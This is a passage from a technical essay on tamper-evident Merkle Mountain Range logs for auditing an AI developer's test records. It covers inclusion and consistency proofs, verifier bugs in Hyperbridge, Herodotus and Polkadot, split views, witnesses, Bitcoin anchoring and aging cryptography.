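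The draft leaves two checks to the auditor. The first is that the position in a receipt belongs to a leaf, because a receipt can give the position of any node. The second, which the draft recommends, is that the proof's length fits the size of the log. An inclusion receipt doesn't give that size, so the auditor has to get it from a signed log head. Receipts for Certificate Transparency trees include the size, and their standard allows inclusion proofs only for leaves.

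A receipt also reveals its record's position in the log. Steele and colleagues give the example of a log that contains only notices of security breaches, where a receipt would show how many breaches came before. An AI developer that logged only serious incidents would have the same problem. A receipt for node 3, which can only be the third record, would show that there had been two earlier incidents. If the log mixed incidents with thousands of routine test results, a receipt would reveal much less about the number of incidents.

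The draft has no official standing, and it lists its working group as "TBD". IANA's *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE)*, the official register of codes for this format, lists only one type of log, the Certificate Transparency tree. Bryce has asked for a code for the MMR. The standard requires software to accept only registered types, so a program that follows it strictly would reject an MMR receipt today.

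Bryce's 2024 draft lists an implementation of this design by DataTrails, where Bryce then worked, as "used in production". It also notes that the cryptocurrency software Grin hashes positions in the same way, but counts them from 0 and uses a different hash function. Grin's proofs would therefore fail in software written for Bryce's format.

### How checking software fails

The collision argument protects an auditor only if the software carries out every step. On April 13, 2026, attackers got past an MMR check in Hyperbridge without breaking a hash function. Hyperbridge lets people use tokens from the Polkadot blockchain on Ethereum and other blockchains. Its program on Ethereum acts on a message only if an MMR proof shows that the message is in a log with a known root.

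Verichains' *How a Missing Bounds Check Led to $237K Exploit on Hyperbridge* explains the fault. The attacker submitted a forged message and claimed that the log contained one record and that the message was record number 1. Hyperbridge numbers records from 0, so a log with one record has no number 1, but the program didn't check this. It looked for the message in the log's only mountain and didn't find it. When a mountain contains none of the records in question, the program takes the mountain's peak directly from the proof. The attacker had put the real root there, so the program compared the real root with itself and accepted the message without ever using its hash.

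The forged message gave the attacker control over a type of token, and the attacker created a billion of them. One line of code checking that the record number was smaller than the number of records would have prevented this. The 2021 Certificate Transparency standard already included that check. Using the log's true size would not have been enough, because an attacker could still have given a record number past the end of the log and supplied all the real peaks.

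Early reports understated the losses. The Block's *Attacker exploits Polkadot-based Hyperbridge to mint 1 billion bridged DOT, nets $237K* (2026) took its profit figure from the security firm CertiK. *Independent On-Chain Investigation*, a post on Polkadot's forum, later traced about $845,000 to two groups of addresses. One group struck 53 minutes before the other and took ether, Ethereum's own currency, directly. On April 15, Hyperbridge put the losses at about $2.5 million. The post does not explain the difference of roughly $1.65 million, which may include further thefts or the cost of refilling Hyperbridge's incentive pools. The traced sum is the firmest figure for what the attackers took, but the full cost was probably higher.

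If a log publishes only its root, a user may be able to corrupt it with a false list of peaks. Herodotus, a service for proving facts about a blockchain's past, stored the root and size of its MMR and relied on users to supply the peaks whenever they added a record. It hashed the supplied peaks together with the size and compared the result with the stored root. ChainSecurity's *Merkle Mountain Range (MMR)* (2023) describes how a false list could pass this check. In the seven-record example, the true list is N6, N9 and N10, but a list of just N6 and H(N9 ∥ N10) gives the same root. Submitting the false list could make the log grow in the wrong shape, after which honest proofs might fail.

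The same weakness let someone pass off an interior node as a leaf. In the seven-record example, someone could present N5 as a leaf and send only N2 as its proof, since H(N2 ∥ N5) is N6. An auditor who hashed the actual record would probably notice, because the supposed record would be a pair of hashes rather than, say, a test score, but one who accepted the leaf without hashing the record, perhaps because it was a huge file of model weights, might not. Herodotus fixed the faults by checking the number of peaks against the size of the log and the length of each proof against the height of the tree.

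Testing could have revealed both faults. Verichains points out that trying random record numbers would have exposed the Hyperbridge fault at once. ChainSecurity's *Herodotus on Starknet Security Audit* concludes that more thorough testing could have caught most of the reported problems early.

### Rules for an auditor's software

Hyperbridge and Herodotus had to guard against outsiders. An auditor has to guard against the log operator, which here is the AI developer, and so shouldn't rely on checking software that the developer supplies. The auditor's own software should do the following:

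1. Check the signature on the log head, and take the size and peaks from there rather than from the proof. If the head contains only a root, check that the supplied peaks produce it.
2. Count the peaks. There should be one for every 1 in the number of records written in binary.
3. Compute the leaf from the record and its salt, and reject a salt of the wrong length.
4. Reject any position that is past the end of the log or is not a leaf.
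5. Work out which mountain contains the record, and require exactly as many hashes as that mountain is tall.
6. Compare the result with the peak of that mountain, rather than accepting a match with any peak on the list.
7. Return yes only if every check succeeds.

The third of seven records is in the first mountain, which has a height of 2, so the software would accept only a proof with two hashes that ends at N6.

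These checks take little code, but the auditor should test them with invalid proofs as well as valid ones, because software that accepts every valid proof may still have the Hyperbridge fault. Useful invalid cases include an altered score, a missing hash, an extra hash, an interior node and a position just past the end of the log.

### Proving that a record is absent

An MMR can't compactly prove that a record is not in the log, although some descriptions, such as Chainscore's *What is a Merkle Mountain Range (MMR)?*, wrongly credit it with "proof of non-inclusion for any element". In another entry, Chainscore explains that such a proof usually relies on sorted leaves. If a tree sorts results by test number, a developer can prove that test 42 is missing by showing that tests 41 and 43 are next to each other. An MMR stores records in order of arrival, so the result of test 42 could be anywhere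 in the log.

In 2017, someone on the Bitcoin developers' mailing list asked whether an MMR with entries in order of arrival could efficiently prove that something doesn't exist. In *A Better MMR Definition*, Todd (2017) asked why anyone would want that and instead offered a "spentness" proof, which shows that someone has already spent a particular coin.

An AI auditor would want proofs of absence, for example to check a developer's claim that its log contains no failed run of a certain test. The only general way to confirm such a claim is to open every record. Sending only the leaves, which take up just 32 megabytes for a million records, wouldn't help because the salts prevent the auditor from recognizing a record by its leaf.

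An MMR can prove the narrower claim that the developer logged nothing between the first test plan and the score, because inclusion proofs for the second and third records show that they are next to each other. To prove that a particular test was not logged anywhere, a developer could keep a separate tree sorted by test number and record its root in the log from time to time. Someone would have to check that the whole tree was in order, since a developer could otherwise hide test 42 in the wrong place. Even a correctly sorted tree would show only that the developer had not logged a test, and the developer might still have run it.

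## Proving that earlier records were not changed

The developer could lower the score in the third record from 62% to 26%, recompute every hash above it, and sign a head for the rebuilt log. The 26% record would then have a valid inclusion proof, because it is in the rebuilt log. An auditor who looks only at today's log couldn't tell that last month's log had a different score in that record.

An auditor who kept last month's head can use a consistency proof to check all the records it covers at once, without seeing any of them. The proof connects every peak in the old head to a peak in the new head. Each old peak depends on the content and order of the records beneath it, so nobody could have changed, moved or removed one without finding a hash collision. An inclusion proof against the old head would check only a single record, so the auditor would need one for every record, including confidential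 ones.

Cevallos and colleagues call this proof an increment proof and list five other names for it, including "ancestry proof", the name used in Polkadot's software.

### From seven records to eight

The auditor has the seven-record head, with peaks N6, N9 and N10. The developer adds the eighth record and signs a new head, whose only peak is N14. In Bryce's draft, the consistency proof is a list of paths, one for each old peak. (The formulas below leave out the draft's position numbers.)

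| Old peak | Hashes the developer sends | What the auditor computes |
|---|---|---|
| N6 | N13 | H(N6 ∥ N13) |
| N9 | N12, N6 | H(N6 ∥ H(N9 ∥ N12)) |
| N10 | N11, N9, N6 | H(N6 ∥ H(N9 ∥ H(N10 ∥ N11))) |

All three results must equal the N14 in the new head.

The developer sends six hashes here, but the auditor needs only N11, the leaf of the new record. The auditor already has N6 and N9, and can compute N12 from N10 and N11, then N13 from N9 and N12. Cevallos and colleagues define a shorter proof that leaves out whatever the auditor already holds, so here it would contain only N11. Bryce's version is longer, but software can check each path with the same code it uses for inclusion proofs.

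Some old peaks are still peaks after the log grows. For example, the ninth record becomes node 15 (N15), a mountain of its own, and N14 remains a peak. The proof from eight records to nine therefore has an empty path for N14 and includes N15 as an additional peak on the right.

The proofs stay small in a large log. Suppose a log grows from 1,000,000 records to 1,048,576, so its seven mountains merge into one. Bryce's format needs 41 hashes, or about 1.3 kilobytes, to show that the first million records are unchanged. The shorter version needs eight hashes, or 256 bytes.

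### Why the lowered score fails

Changing the score to 26% changes N3, N5 and N6, and leaves every other hash in the seven-record log alone. If N6* is the altered peak, the rebuilt eight-record log has the peak

N14* = H(N6* ∥ N13)

The auditor still has the original N6. To connect it to the new head, the developer must find a hash X such that H(N6 ∥ X) = N14*. N6 ∥ X and N6* ∥ N13 would then form a hash collision, so the developer can't feasibly find X.

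The paths from N9 and N10 still work if the developer puts N6* in them, so two of the three old peaks would pass. Software that checked only the newest peak would miss the change.

Meiklejohn and colleagues formally define this protection as append-only security, which requires that no one can feasibly produce a valid consistency proof between two heads unless the newer list of records begins with the entire older list.

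A record is protected only once someone outside the developer has a head that covers it. If the developer publishes heads on March 1 and April 1 but none in between, it can log a score on March 3 and change it on March 20 without any later proof failing. Publishing a head every hour would shrink that window to an hour and take very little extra work.

### Checking a log over many months

Consistency proofs can be chained. If February's log begins with all of January's log unchanged, and March's begins with all of February's unchanged, then March's also begins with all of January's unchanged. An auditor who checks each new head against the previous one can therefore keep only the latest head.

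An auditor who has been away for a year can check the whole chain of proofs at once. Under Bryce's draft, the auditor starts with the peaks from the saved January head, applies the first proof to get February's peaks, then applies the next proof to those, and so on to December. The auditor checks the signature only on the final list of peaks.

The developer could also supply a single proof from January to December, which would usually be smaller but wouldn't test the heads in between. Suppose the developer printed its June head in a system card and later changed a record from May. The single proof would still pass, because January's log didn't contain the May record and December's contains only the new version. The auditor should therefore chain the proofs through every published head and compare the peaks computed for June with the ones in the system card.

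It makes sense for an auditor to keep every head, since each is signed evidence of what the developer committed to at the time. For a log of up to a million records, ten years of daily heads would take up less than 3 megabytes. The auditor should also save the developer's public key and store everything where the developer can't change it. An auditor without an earlier head can't do this check and would have to get one from someone who has one.

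### What a failed proof reveals

A single proof may fail only because a software bug or a different hashing convention produced the wrong hashes. If the developer can't produce a valid proof after a few attempts, the auditor can conclude that the new log doesn't extend the old one. Either someone changed the history or the developer has lost the hashes needed to show otherwise.

A consistency proof can fail for an innocent reason. Suppose a disk breaks, and engineers restore the log from a backup made before the last signed head. They then add new records, some in positions that belonged to lost ones. No consistency proof from the last signed head will work after that. The auditor has to find out what happened by other means, such as backups, access logs and interviews.

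The failure also does not identify the altered record. In the example, only the path from N6 fails, which suggests that the change is somewhere in the first four records. The same clue would be weak in a log of a million records, because the first mountain would contain more than half of them. A developer trying to hide the location could also send invalid data for every path.

If someone still has the hashes of the old log, the auditor can find an altered record quickly. Cevallos and colleagues describe a "bisection game" from blockchain research, in which a user compares two versions of a tree from the top down. The auditor would start with the two versions of node 6 and ask for the hashes of their children. Node 2 is the same in both versions, but node 5 is different. Node 5's child, node 3, is also different, so the third record has changed. The search takes at most 19 rounds below a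 peak in a log of a million records, but it finds only the first altered record.

The auditor could avoid depending on anyone else by saving a copy of all the leaves and recomputing the peaks to check the copy when it arrives. If a later proof fails, the auditor can compare the old leaves with the new ones to find every position that has changed. The copy is small and the salts keep the records confidential, so a developer would have little reason to refuse to provide it.

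Even then, the auditor would know only that the third record had changed, not that the score used to be 62%. But an auditor who had saved the original record, its salt and its inclusion proof could show anyone two heads signed by the developer, with different scores at node 3.

### The Polkadot flaw

In April 2026, a post on Polkadot's forum, *Relay Chain Vulnerability*, disclosed that the blockchain's software had been accepting false consistency proofs.

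Polkadot's validators run the computers that confirm transactions, and they put up a deposit for good behavior. They regularly sign the root of an MMR that covers the blockchain's history. If a validator signs a root from a false history, anyone can report it. The report includes the peaks of the real MMR at that point, with a proof connecting them to the current root. The software combines the old peaks into an old root and compares it with the one the validator signed. If they differ, the validator loses half the deposit.

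The software didn't check that the old peaks were connected to the current root. An attacker could invent a set of old peaks, and the software would combine them into a root that had never existed. An honest validator's signed root would differ from this one, so the validator would look guilty. Everything else the attacker needed was public.

The cause seems to have been that the software ran the right check and then ignored the answer. Parity Technologies' *Polkadot stable2603-1*, the release notes for a patched version, describes the fix as "check verify_ancestor() output". Similarly, in the code published with *Merkle mountain range*, the documentation for Polkadot's MMR library, the function for inclusion proofs tests whether the answer was yes, while the function for old peaks only passes on errors. The same documentation calls the library "experimental and not proven to work in production".

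The flaw was in Polkadot's live software for about 485 days, by the forum post's count, before the developers merged a fix on April 13, the day of the Hyperbridge attack. Nobody seems to have used it, since the relevant list of reports had been empty for 4,713 sessions. The post traces the attack through the code but doesn't describe a successful test. It estimates that an attacker could have kept 199 of the 600 validators disabled at a time, slowing block production from one block every 6 seconds to one every 8 or 9. An earlier version also predicted that transfers to Ethereum would halt, but its author withdrew this after another forum user pointed out that disabled validators would still sign. Penalties would have taken deposits only after 28 days, which gave the community time to cancel false ones by vote.

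The flaw in Polkadot could have made honest validators look guilty, and the same kind of flaw in an audit of an AI developer could make a rewritten log appear unchanged. The auditor's software has to connect the saved head to the old peaks and the old peaks to the new head. Polkadot's software failed to enforce the second connection. If an auditor's software skipped the first, the developer could send N6*, N9 and N10 as the "old" peaks, with a valid proof that they lead to N14*.

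Auditors should treat old peaks as unproven until they match a head that the auditor saved, and should accept the new head only if every old peak leads to it. The simplest way to guarantee the match is to take the peaks from the saved head and ignore any that the developer sends. If the saved head contains only a root, the developer has to send the peaks, and the auditor must check the number of peaks as well as the root because of the weakness that ChainSecurity found in Herodotus.

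Tests should include a case with invented old peaks and a genuine new head. This would probably have exposed the Polkadot flaw before it reached the live network.

### Correcting an honest mistake

Developers often have good reasons to correct a score, as Anthropic did with one of Opus 4.6's exam results. In a log, the developer should correct the score by adding a new record and leaving the old one in place.

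Suppose the 62% score was a real mistake, because the grading software had counted some answers twice, and the right figure is 58%. The eighth record could then contain:

- the position of the original record (node 3) and its leaf hash, N3
- the corrected score, 58%
- the reason for the change, with the regraded transcripts or their hashes
- the date and the name of whoever approved it

N3 ties the correction to the exact content of the original, so the developer can't later claim that the correction was for something else. The consistency proof from seven records to eight still works because no old hash has changed. An auditor who opens both records can see the two scores and judge whether the explanation is convincing.

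The original record's inclusion proof stays valid forever and does not refer to the correction. A developer could therefore show one person the original and another the correction, depending on which looked better. Meiklejohn and colleagues deal with a similar problem in what they call a verifiable registry, which stores each name's current value and all its earlier ones. A user can ask for the latest value or the full history. They also describe an "oscillation attack", in which the operator gives ordinary users a value that is missing from the history it shows to auditors.

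An AI developer could keep a registry with one entry per test, listing in order every score it has logged for that test, and record the registry's root in the main log. This is probably unnecessary for a small log, because the auditor can ask for every record after the original and look for corrections.

Sometimes a developer has to delete a record, perhaps because a transcript contains someone's personal data. It can erase the text and the salt but keep the leaf, and add a new record explaining the deletion. Later consistency proofs will still work because they use only hashes, but this means they would also work if the developer had erased every record in the log. An auditor who wants to know that the records still exist has to ask to see some of them.

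## Making sure everyone sees the same log

If no outsider has kept an old head, the developer can easily rewrite its log. To change the third record in a log of a million, it has to compute a new leaf and 19 parent hashes, then re-sign any heads it wants to replace. Even recomputing every node takes only about two million hashes, which one processor core can do in seconds if the records are short.

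Two research prototypes for logging AI work have this weakness, as their creators acknowledge. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a software library that records the steps of AI-assisted work in a hash chain. Nakrani edited, moved, deleted or inserted an event in each of 2,000 test logs, and the software detected every change. But the tests didn't include an attacker who recomputes the whole chain after making a change, which Nakrani concedes anyone who controls the storage could do. Keeping the latest hash outside that storage would address this, but Nakrani leaves it to future work. The software took 1.21 seconds to recompute and check 100,000 events, so at that rate a million would take about 12 seconds.

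*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, which logs what AI agents do on a user's own computer. It defends against the agents, but someone with full control of the computer could rebuild its Merkle tree. PunkGo doesn't yet have a way to compare roots with outsiders. Either system might catch an agent with limited permissions, but neither would restrain a company's management.

### Two auditors and two scores

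Even if every auditor saves every head, a developer can still cheat by keeping two logs. Suppose the first has the true score of 62% in the third record and the second has 26%. The developer signs a seven-record head for each and gives them to different auditors:

- Auditor A receives N6, N9 and N10.
- Auditor B receives N6*, N9 and N10.

When the eighth record arrives, the developer adds it to both logs. A gets a valid consistency proof from N6 to N14, and B gets a valid one from N6* to N14*. Neither auditor will ever see a failed proof if the developer runs both logs correctly. This is a split view, and Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that an operator can always create one if each user communicates only with the operator.

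The developer can never merge the two logs, because no later head can contain both N6 and N6* at node 6. A and B would therefore discover the split if they compared heads even once, even years later. If their heads cover the same number of records but have different peaks, the developer's two signatures are all the evidence they need.

Heads of different sizes are harder to compare, and the auditors may need a consistency proof from the developer. With a list of peaks, they often don't need one, because nodes in an MMR never move. For example, a log of 1,000,000 records and the same log with 100 more share six peaks, which cover the first 999,936 records. If any of those six differ, the auditors have found a split without the developer's help, which they couldn't do with only two roots.

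### Publishing heads and comparing them

The simplest remedy is for the developer to publish its signed heads. Its own website is a poor place for them, because the developer could replace the page without notice or send different versions to different visitors. A system card is better, since many people download it and a root is only 64 characters long. But this works only if someone keeps a copy and the auditor gets the head from that copy rather than from the developer. System cards also come out too rarely to protect records made between releases.

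Auditors can also send each other the heads they receive, a practice researchers call gossip. It works if the auditors know about one another and honest auditors have seen each version of the log. It fails if the developer shows a false log only to someone isolated, such as a foreign regulator or an evaluator whose contract forbids sharing. Auditors also find a split only after they compare heads, and by then B may already have relied on the 26% score.

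Meiklejohn and colleagues reported in 2020 that almost nobody had deployed gossip on the web, probably because the proposals required large changes to the internet, communication between many parties, or a blockchain. Kong, James and colleagues found in *CTng* (2026) that nobody had yet standardized or deployed it for Certificate Transparency. These obstacles matter much less for an AI developer with five auditors. A head is a few hundred bytes, and the auditors could email it to each other every week.

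### Witnesses

A witness is an independent party that checks each new head before anyone relies on it. The developer sends the witness the new head and a consistency proof from the last head the witness signed. If the proof is valid, the witness adds its signature. Auditors reject any head without enough witness signatures.

The number required matters. Suppose there are N witnesses and every auditor requires signatures from M of them. Two conflicting heads need 2M signatures between them, so at least 2M − N witnesses must have signed both. An honest witness never signs two conflicting heads, so that many witnesses have to cheat. With five witnesses, the choices are:

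| Signatures required | Witnesses that must cheat for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

Requiring four of five witnesses looks like a sensible choice, but the calculation assumes that all auditors use the same list of witnesses and the same threshold. Meiklejohn and colleagues let each user set their own rule. This is flexible, but if auditor A relied on three witnesses and auditor B on three others, the developer could show each auditor and its witnesses a different log without corrupting anyone.

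A witness receives only hashes and the size of the log, so it can do its job without seeing anything confidential. But because it doesn't examine the records, it would sign a log full of invented test scores. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* similarly explains that a witness for a log of device software couldn't tell whether the software was legitimate.

Some witnesses already exist, mainly for logs of software releases. Transparency.dev describes 15 small devices, called ArmoredWitnesses, run by trusted custodians around the world. Google's TrustFabric team operates the network, and Transparency.dev notes that the network's credibility depends on that one team. An auditor worried about pressure on Google should therefore count the 15 devices as one witness in the calculation above.

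The witness services open to new logs are young. According to Transparency.dev, TrustFabric has a staging (trial) witness and is still preparing its production witness. *The Navigli Staging Witness*, from the log software company Geomys, warns of "decent odds of encountering bugs" and says that its monitoring won't page anyone if the witness goes down. The network company IPng Networks also offers testing and staging witnesses, which its *Certificate Transparency* describes as a courtesy to other developers. An AI developer could experiment with these services now, but would need firmer commitments before relying on them for an audit.

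### Anchoring a head in Bitcoin

Anchoring places a head in an outside system that the developer can't rewrite. With OpenTimestamps, the service that Todd was building when he devised the MMR, it works as follows:

1. The developer's software hashes the signed head and sends the hash to two public servers, called calendars.
2. Each calendar receives the top hash of a Merkle tree that combines all the submissions from the same second.
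3. The calendar later puts a hash covering many such trees into a single Bitcoin transaction.
4. The developer downloads the hashes that connect its head to the Bitcoin block, and stores them with the head.

An auditor can then recompute the path from the head to the block without contacting the calendar. Todd says confirmation takes a few hours, and a block's recorded time is very likely accurate to within two or three hours and almost certainly to within a day. OpenTimestamps' *A timestamping proof standard* says the calendars are free and require no registration. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* reports that Todd used OpenTimestamps on 750 million files.

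The auditor has to assume that Bitcoin's history stays intact and that the hash functions remain secure. The developer has to finish the fourth step, because a calendar could shut down and leave the proof incomplete. Using two calendars reduces that risk.

Anchoring doesn't prevent a split view. Todd describes someone who timestamps two conflicting chat logs, planning to reveal whichever proves useful. Similarly, a developer could anchor both N6 and N6*, then show one auditor N6 and another N6*, each with a genuine Bitcoin proof. The calendars combine the developer's hashes with other users', so an auditor can't list everything the developer has anchored.

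The developer could instead write each head directly to one agreed address on a public blockchain, where auditors could see every head and notice any conflict. This relies on the blockchain's consensus, the process by which its computers agree on a single history. It would be cheaper to use witnesses to rule out a split view and OpenTimestamps to fix the date.

### Why a timestamp gives only the latest date

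Suppose a developer anchors a head in a Bitcoin block on April 6. Every record under that head must have existed by about then, because nobody can hash a record before it exists. If the developer writes a test plan in April and dates it January, the anchor doesn't support the January date.

But the anchor doesn't show that a record was new on April 6. The developer could have obtained an alarming score in January but logged it in April, with an April date, to hide how long management had known. The score would still have a valid inclusion proof and a genuine timestamp.

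To show that a record is no older than a certain date, the developer can use Todd's original idea and include an unpredictable value, such as the hash of the latest Bitcoin block. A record that contains the hash of an April 5 block and sits under a head anchored on April 6 must have been created between those two times. This dates only the record, since the developer could copy a January score into a new April file. Using the block's hash to choose the model's questions from a large set would be stronger, because the transcripts would then depend on a value that didn't exist in January.

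### How Certificate Transparency manages

Most of the experience with these problems comes from Certificate Transparency, which doesn't fully solve them. Before accepting a website's certificate, a browser requires signed promises from more than one log, usually two, to include it. Kong and colleagues count six log operators, among them Google, Cloudflare and Let's Encrypt, and 13 organizations that monitor the logs. They also say that the system has no mechanism to check that everyone sees the same version of a log. Chrome audits a small share of the promises, but the main protection is that an attacker would have to corrupt more than one log. Kong and colleagues propose having the monitors agree on a common view of each log, and their prototype with 32 monitors tolerates eight dishonest ones.

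Outside monitoring has caught errors in logs. On June 30, 2021, a monitor run by the security researcher Andrew Ayer found that the first 65,569,149 certificates in a log called Yeti 2022 didn't match the root the log had signed. Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, traced the problem to entry 65,562,066, where a single bit of the hash had flipped, probably from a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. Ayer confirmed the flip by changing each bit of the correct hash in turn until one result matched the tree.

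The operator couldn't repair the log without either finding a certificate that matched the wrong hash, which is infeasible, or signing a second root for the same number of entries, which would have created a split view. The operator made the log read-only, and browsers prepared to stop relying on it. Websites kept working because their certificates also had promises of inclusion from other logs.

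An AI developer with one log would have no such backup. If a bit flip corrupted its log, it could close the log, start another, and make the old log's last head the first record of the new one, with an explanation. It should agree on this procedure with its auditors in advance, because a developer that wanted to hide a bad record could falsely claim that a bit flip had corrupted its log.

Innocent failures are fairly common. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 log failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which ended the log. In four cases, the operator had signed inconsistent heads. One of these operators had reused a real log's key for a test log, and another had spoiled two logs by connecting a test log to the real log's data. Ayer attributes one failure to a security compromise and most of the others to design faults and operating mistakes. An auditor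 who finds a split view should therefore investigate before assuming fraud. Ayer thinks that better software habits, such as issuing a receipt only after the log has stored a signed head that covers the record, would have prevented 12 to 18 of the failures.

The system also depends on a few diligent people. *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards* (Valenta, 2025) announced that a new Cloudflare log had missing data and credited Chrome's team with noticing the problem. A member of that team replied that Ayer deserved the credit. An AI developer's log would interest far fewer people, so someone would probably have to pay for regular checks.

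Merkle Tree Certificates, a newer design for web certificates, are closer to what an AI developer would do because each certificate authority (an organization that issues certificates) runs its own log (InfoQ, 2025). ISRG, the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, aims to have a trial service by late 2026 and a full one in 2027. A certificate authority has a strong reason to log everything, since a certificate can't exist outside the log. That reason doesn't apply to an AI developer, whose bad test results exist whether or not they are logged.

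### Transparency services

A developer could also send its heads to an outside organization that keeps its own log. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes the IETF's general design for this, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). The issuer, here the AI developer, signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature and applies its own admission rules, adds the statement to its log, and returns a receipt that anyone can verify later. Birkholz and colleagues compare this to using a notary.

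The developer's statement could be a head of its MMR. The service wouldn't need to support MMRs, because the design lets it treat a statement's contents as opaque. The register of receipt formats lists only the Certificate Transparency tree, but that wouldn't be a problem, because the receipt would come from the service's log rather than the developer's MMR.

A transparency service acts as a witness only if its admission rules require a consistency proof. Otherwise, it would accept two conflicting heads from the same developer, though both would be in its log, where an auditor with access could find them. The service could also show different logs to different people. The standard forbids this but lets each service choose how to prevent it, such as with protected hardware or a consensus protocol. A developer can make a split harder to hide by registering the same head with several services.

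The IETF published the architecture in June 2026 as a standards-track document. The programming interface that services would share was still a draft in May. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), the version released that month, is due to expire on November 14. The architecture document takes all its examples from software supply chains, but it describes the architecture as applicable to other kinds of statement. It also warns that an issuer can register false statements, or register some and withhold others.

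### The unprotected interval

None of these remedies protects a record until an outsider has a head that covers it. With weekly heads, a record can go unprotected for almost a week, and the average is half a week if records arrive evenly. A developer that logs a million records a year would have up to about 19,000 of them unprotected at once. With hourly heads, it would have up to about 114.

The interval ends when the outsider receives the head. The developer chooses the head's timestamp, so the timestamp can't be used as the endpoint. If the only outside copy is a Bitcoin anchor, the interval includes the few hours of waiting for confirmation. A witness can sign within seconds, which makes the interval shorter.

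A fixed schedule is also less useful than well-timed heads. A developer is most tempted to change a test plan just after seeing the scores. It could request a witnessed head right after logging the plan, wait for it before starting the test, and get another as soon as it has logged the scores. This adds two heads per test and protects the plan before anyone knows the result, even if routine heads come out only once a week.

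### When the cryptography gets old

Auditors may want to check a log ten years after a model's release. Some of the log's cryptography may be weak by then, and signatures and hashes fail in different ways.

If someone breaks the signature method, they can sign false, backdated heads in the developer's name. The hashes still work, so a head that an auditor saved earlier still commits to the same records. But the auditor would have trouble proving to anyone else that the head is genuine, since the developer could now dismiss it as a forgery. An anchor from before the break solves this if it covers the signature as well as the head. Todd makes the same point about a software package whose developer later revoked a stolen key. Users can still trust the signature if a timestamp shows that it came before the revocation.

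Before its signature method becomes insecure, the developer can sign its latest head with a newer method. That head covers all the earlier records, so one new signature is enough for the whole log. To preserve the old heads as evidence too, the developer can add them to the log as records before signing.

A broken hash function is a more serious problem, because someone could replace a record without changing the head above it. With older hash functions, researchers first found collisions, which are pairs of files with the same hash. Collisions would endanger new records, but not ones made before anyone could find a collision. If someone later found a way to create a different file with the same hash as an existing one, every old record would be at risk.

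Signing or anchoring the old head again wouldn't help in that case, because the replaced record would still lead to the same head. The developer has to build a second tree from the records and their salts with a stronger hash function, and anchor the new head while the old function is still secure. Auditors can then open a sample of records and check each one against both trees. Hashing a million 100-kilobyte transcripts takes about eight minutes on one core if the new function is as fast as SHA-256. The developer can't rehash records whose text it has erased, but it can put their old leaves into the new tree as placeholders.

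Log operators now have a reason to make these preparations soon. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the algorithms. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, from the US standards institute NIST. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

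Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies had backed the US government's call for a faster transition. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took the December 5 statement as a strong sign that no general collapse is imminent.

An operator can't tell from this whether its own log is affected. It can still anchor its existing heads now and sign each new one twice, with its current method and a post-quantum one. IPng Networks already publishes both kinds of key for its witnesses. The smallest signatures under ML-DSA, one of the NIST post-quantum standards, are 2,420 bytes, so a second signature on hourly heads would add only about 21 megabytes a year. The NIST standards cover signatures and the exchange of secret keys, so adopting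 them wouldn't fix a weak hash function inside the log. The developer would still have to rehash the original records, which it can do only if it has kept them and their salts.

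## How a blockchain differs from a laboratory's internal log

A blockchain is a list of transactions that many computers maintain together with nobody in charge. The transactions come in batches called blocks, and each block starts with a header, a short summary that includes the hash of the previous header, so the headers form a hash chain. Cevallos and colleagues note that most networks, including Bitcoin and Ethereum, still link their headers this way instead of using an MMR. Their resistance to rewriting must therefore come from something else, and a laboratory doesn't get it automatically by adopting an MMR.

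### What blockchains use an MMR for

An MMR mainly helps light clients, such as phone wallets, which can't store the whole blockchain. Full nodes, the computers that store and check every block, already have all the data. With a plain hash chain, a light client has to download every header, and Ethereum's headers came to more than 10 gigabytes by 2025.

*FlyClient* (Bünz, Kiffer and colleagues, 2020) proposes a shortcut for blockchains that use proof of work. On these networks, computers called miners compete to solve a puzzle that takes an enormous number of hash computations. The winner adds the next block and earns new coins, and everyone follows the chain with the most work behind it. Under FlyClient, each header also contains the root of an MMR of all earlier headers. A light client checks a chain in four steps:

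1. Download the newest header, which contains the latest MMR root.
2. Choose earlier blocks at random, with a preference for recent ones.
3. Get the header of each chosen block from a full node, with an inclusion proof.
4. Check the proof, the puzzle solution, and that the older root in that header fits the same MMR.

An attacker with less computing power than the honest miners can't solve enough puzzles to fill a false chain of the same length, so some of that chain's blocks must be fakes. A client that inspects blocks at random will almost certainly find one. For 7 million Ethereum blocks, the client inspected only about 600, and the proof took up 524 kilobytes instead of about 3.5 gigabytes.

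The MMR stops a dishonest node from answering every request with a genuine block from somewhere else in the chain, and the puzzle solutions expose fake blocks. A test score has no puzzle solution attached, so an auditor who opened 600 random records from a laboratory's log could confirm that the records were in the log, but not that they were true.

The cryptocurrency Zcash has included Merkle Mountain Range roots in its blocks since July 2020. The specification, *FlyClient – Consensus-Layer Changes* (Lai, Prestwich and Konstantopoulos, 2019), requires every valid block to contain the correct root. The miner computes the root, and every full node, such as one running the Zcash Foundation's software, compares it with the root of its own copy of the range. If the two differ, the nodes reject the block, and the miner receives no reward and has wasted the electricity used to mine it.

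*Catching the Fly* (Perazzo and Capecchi, 2026) presents the first software to produce FlyClient proofs for Zcash. For more than five years before that, thousands of blocks a week carried a root that no FlyClient user relied on, but nodes checked it anyway because they had to. A laboratory's log has no such automatic checking.

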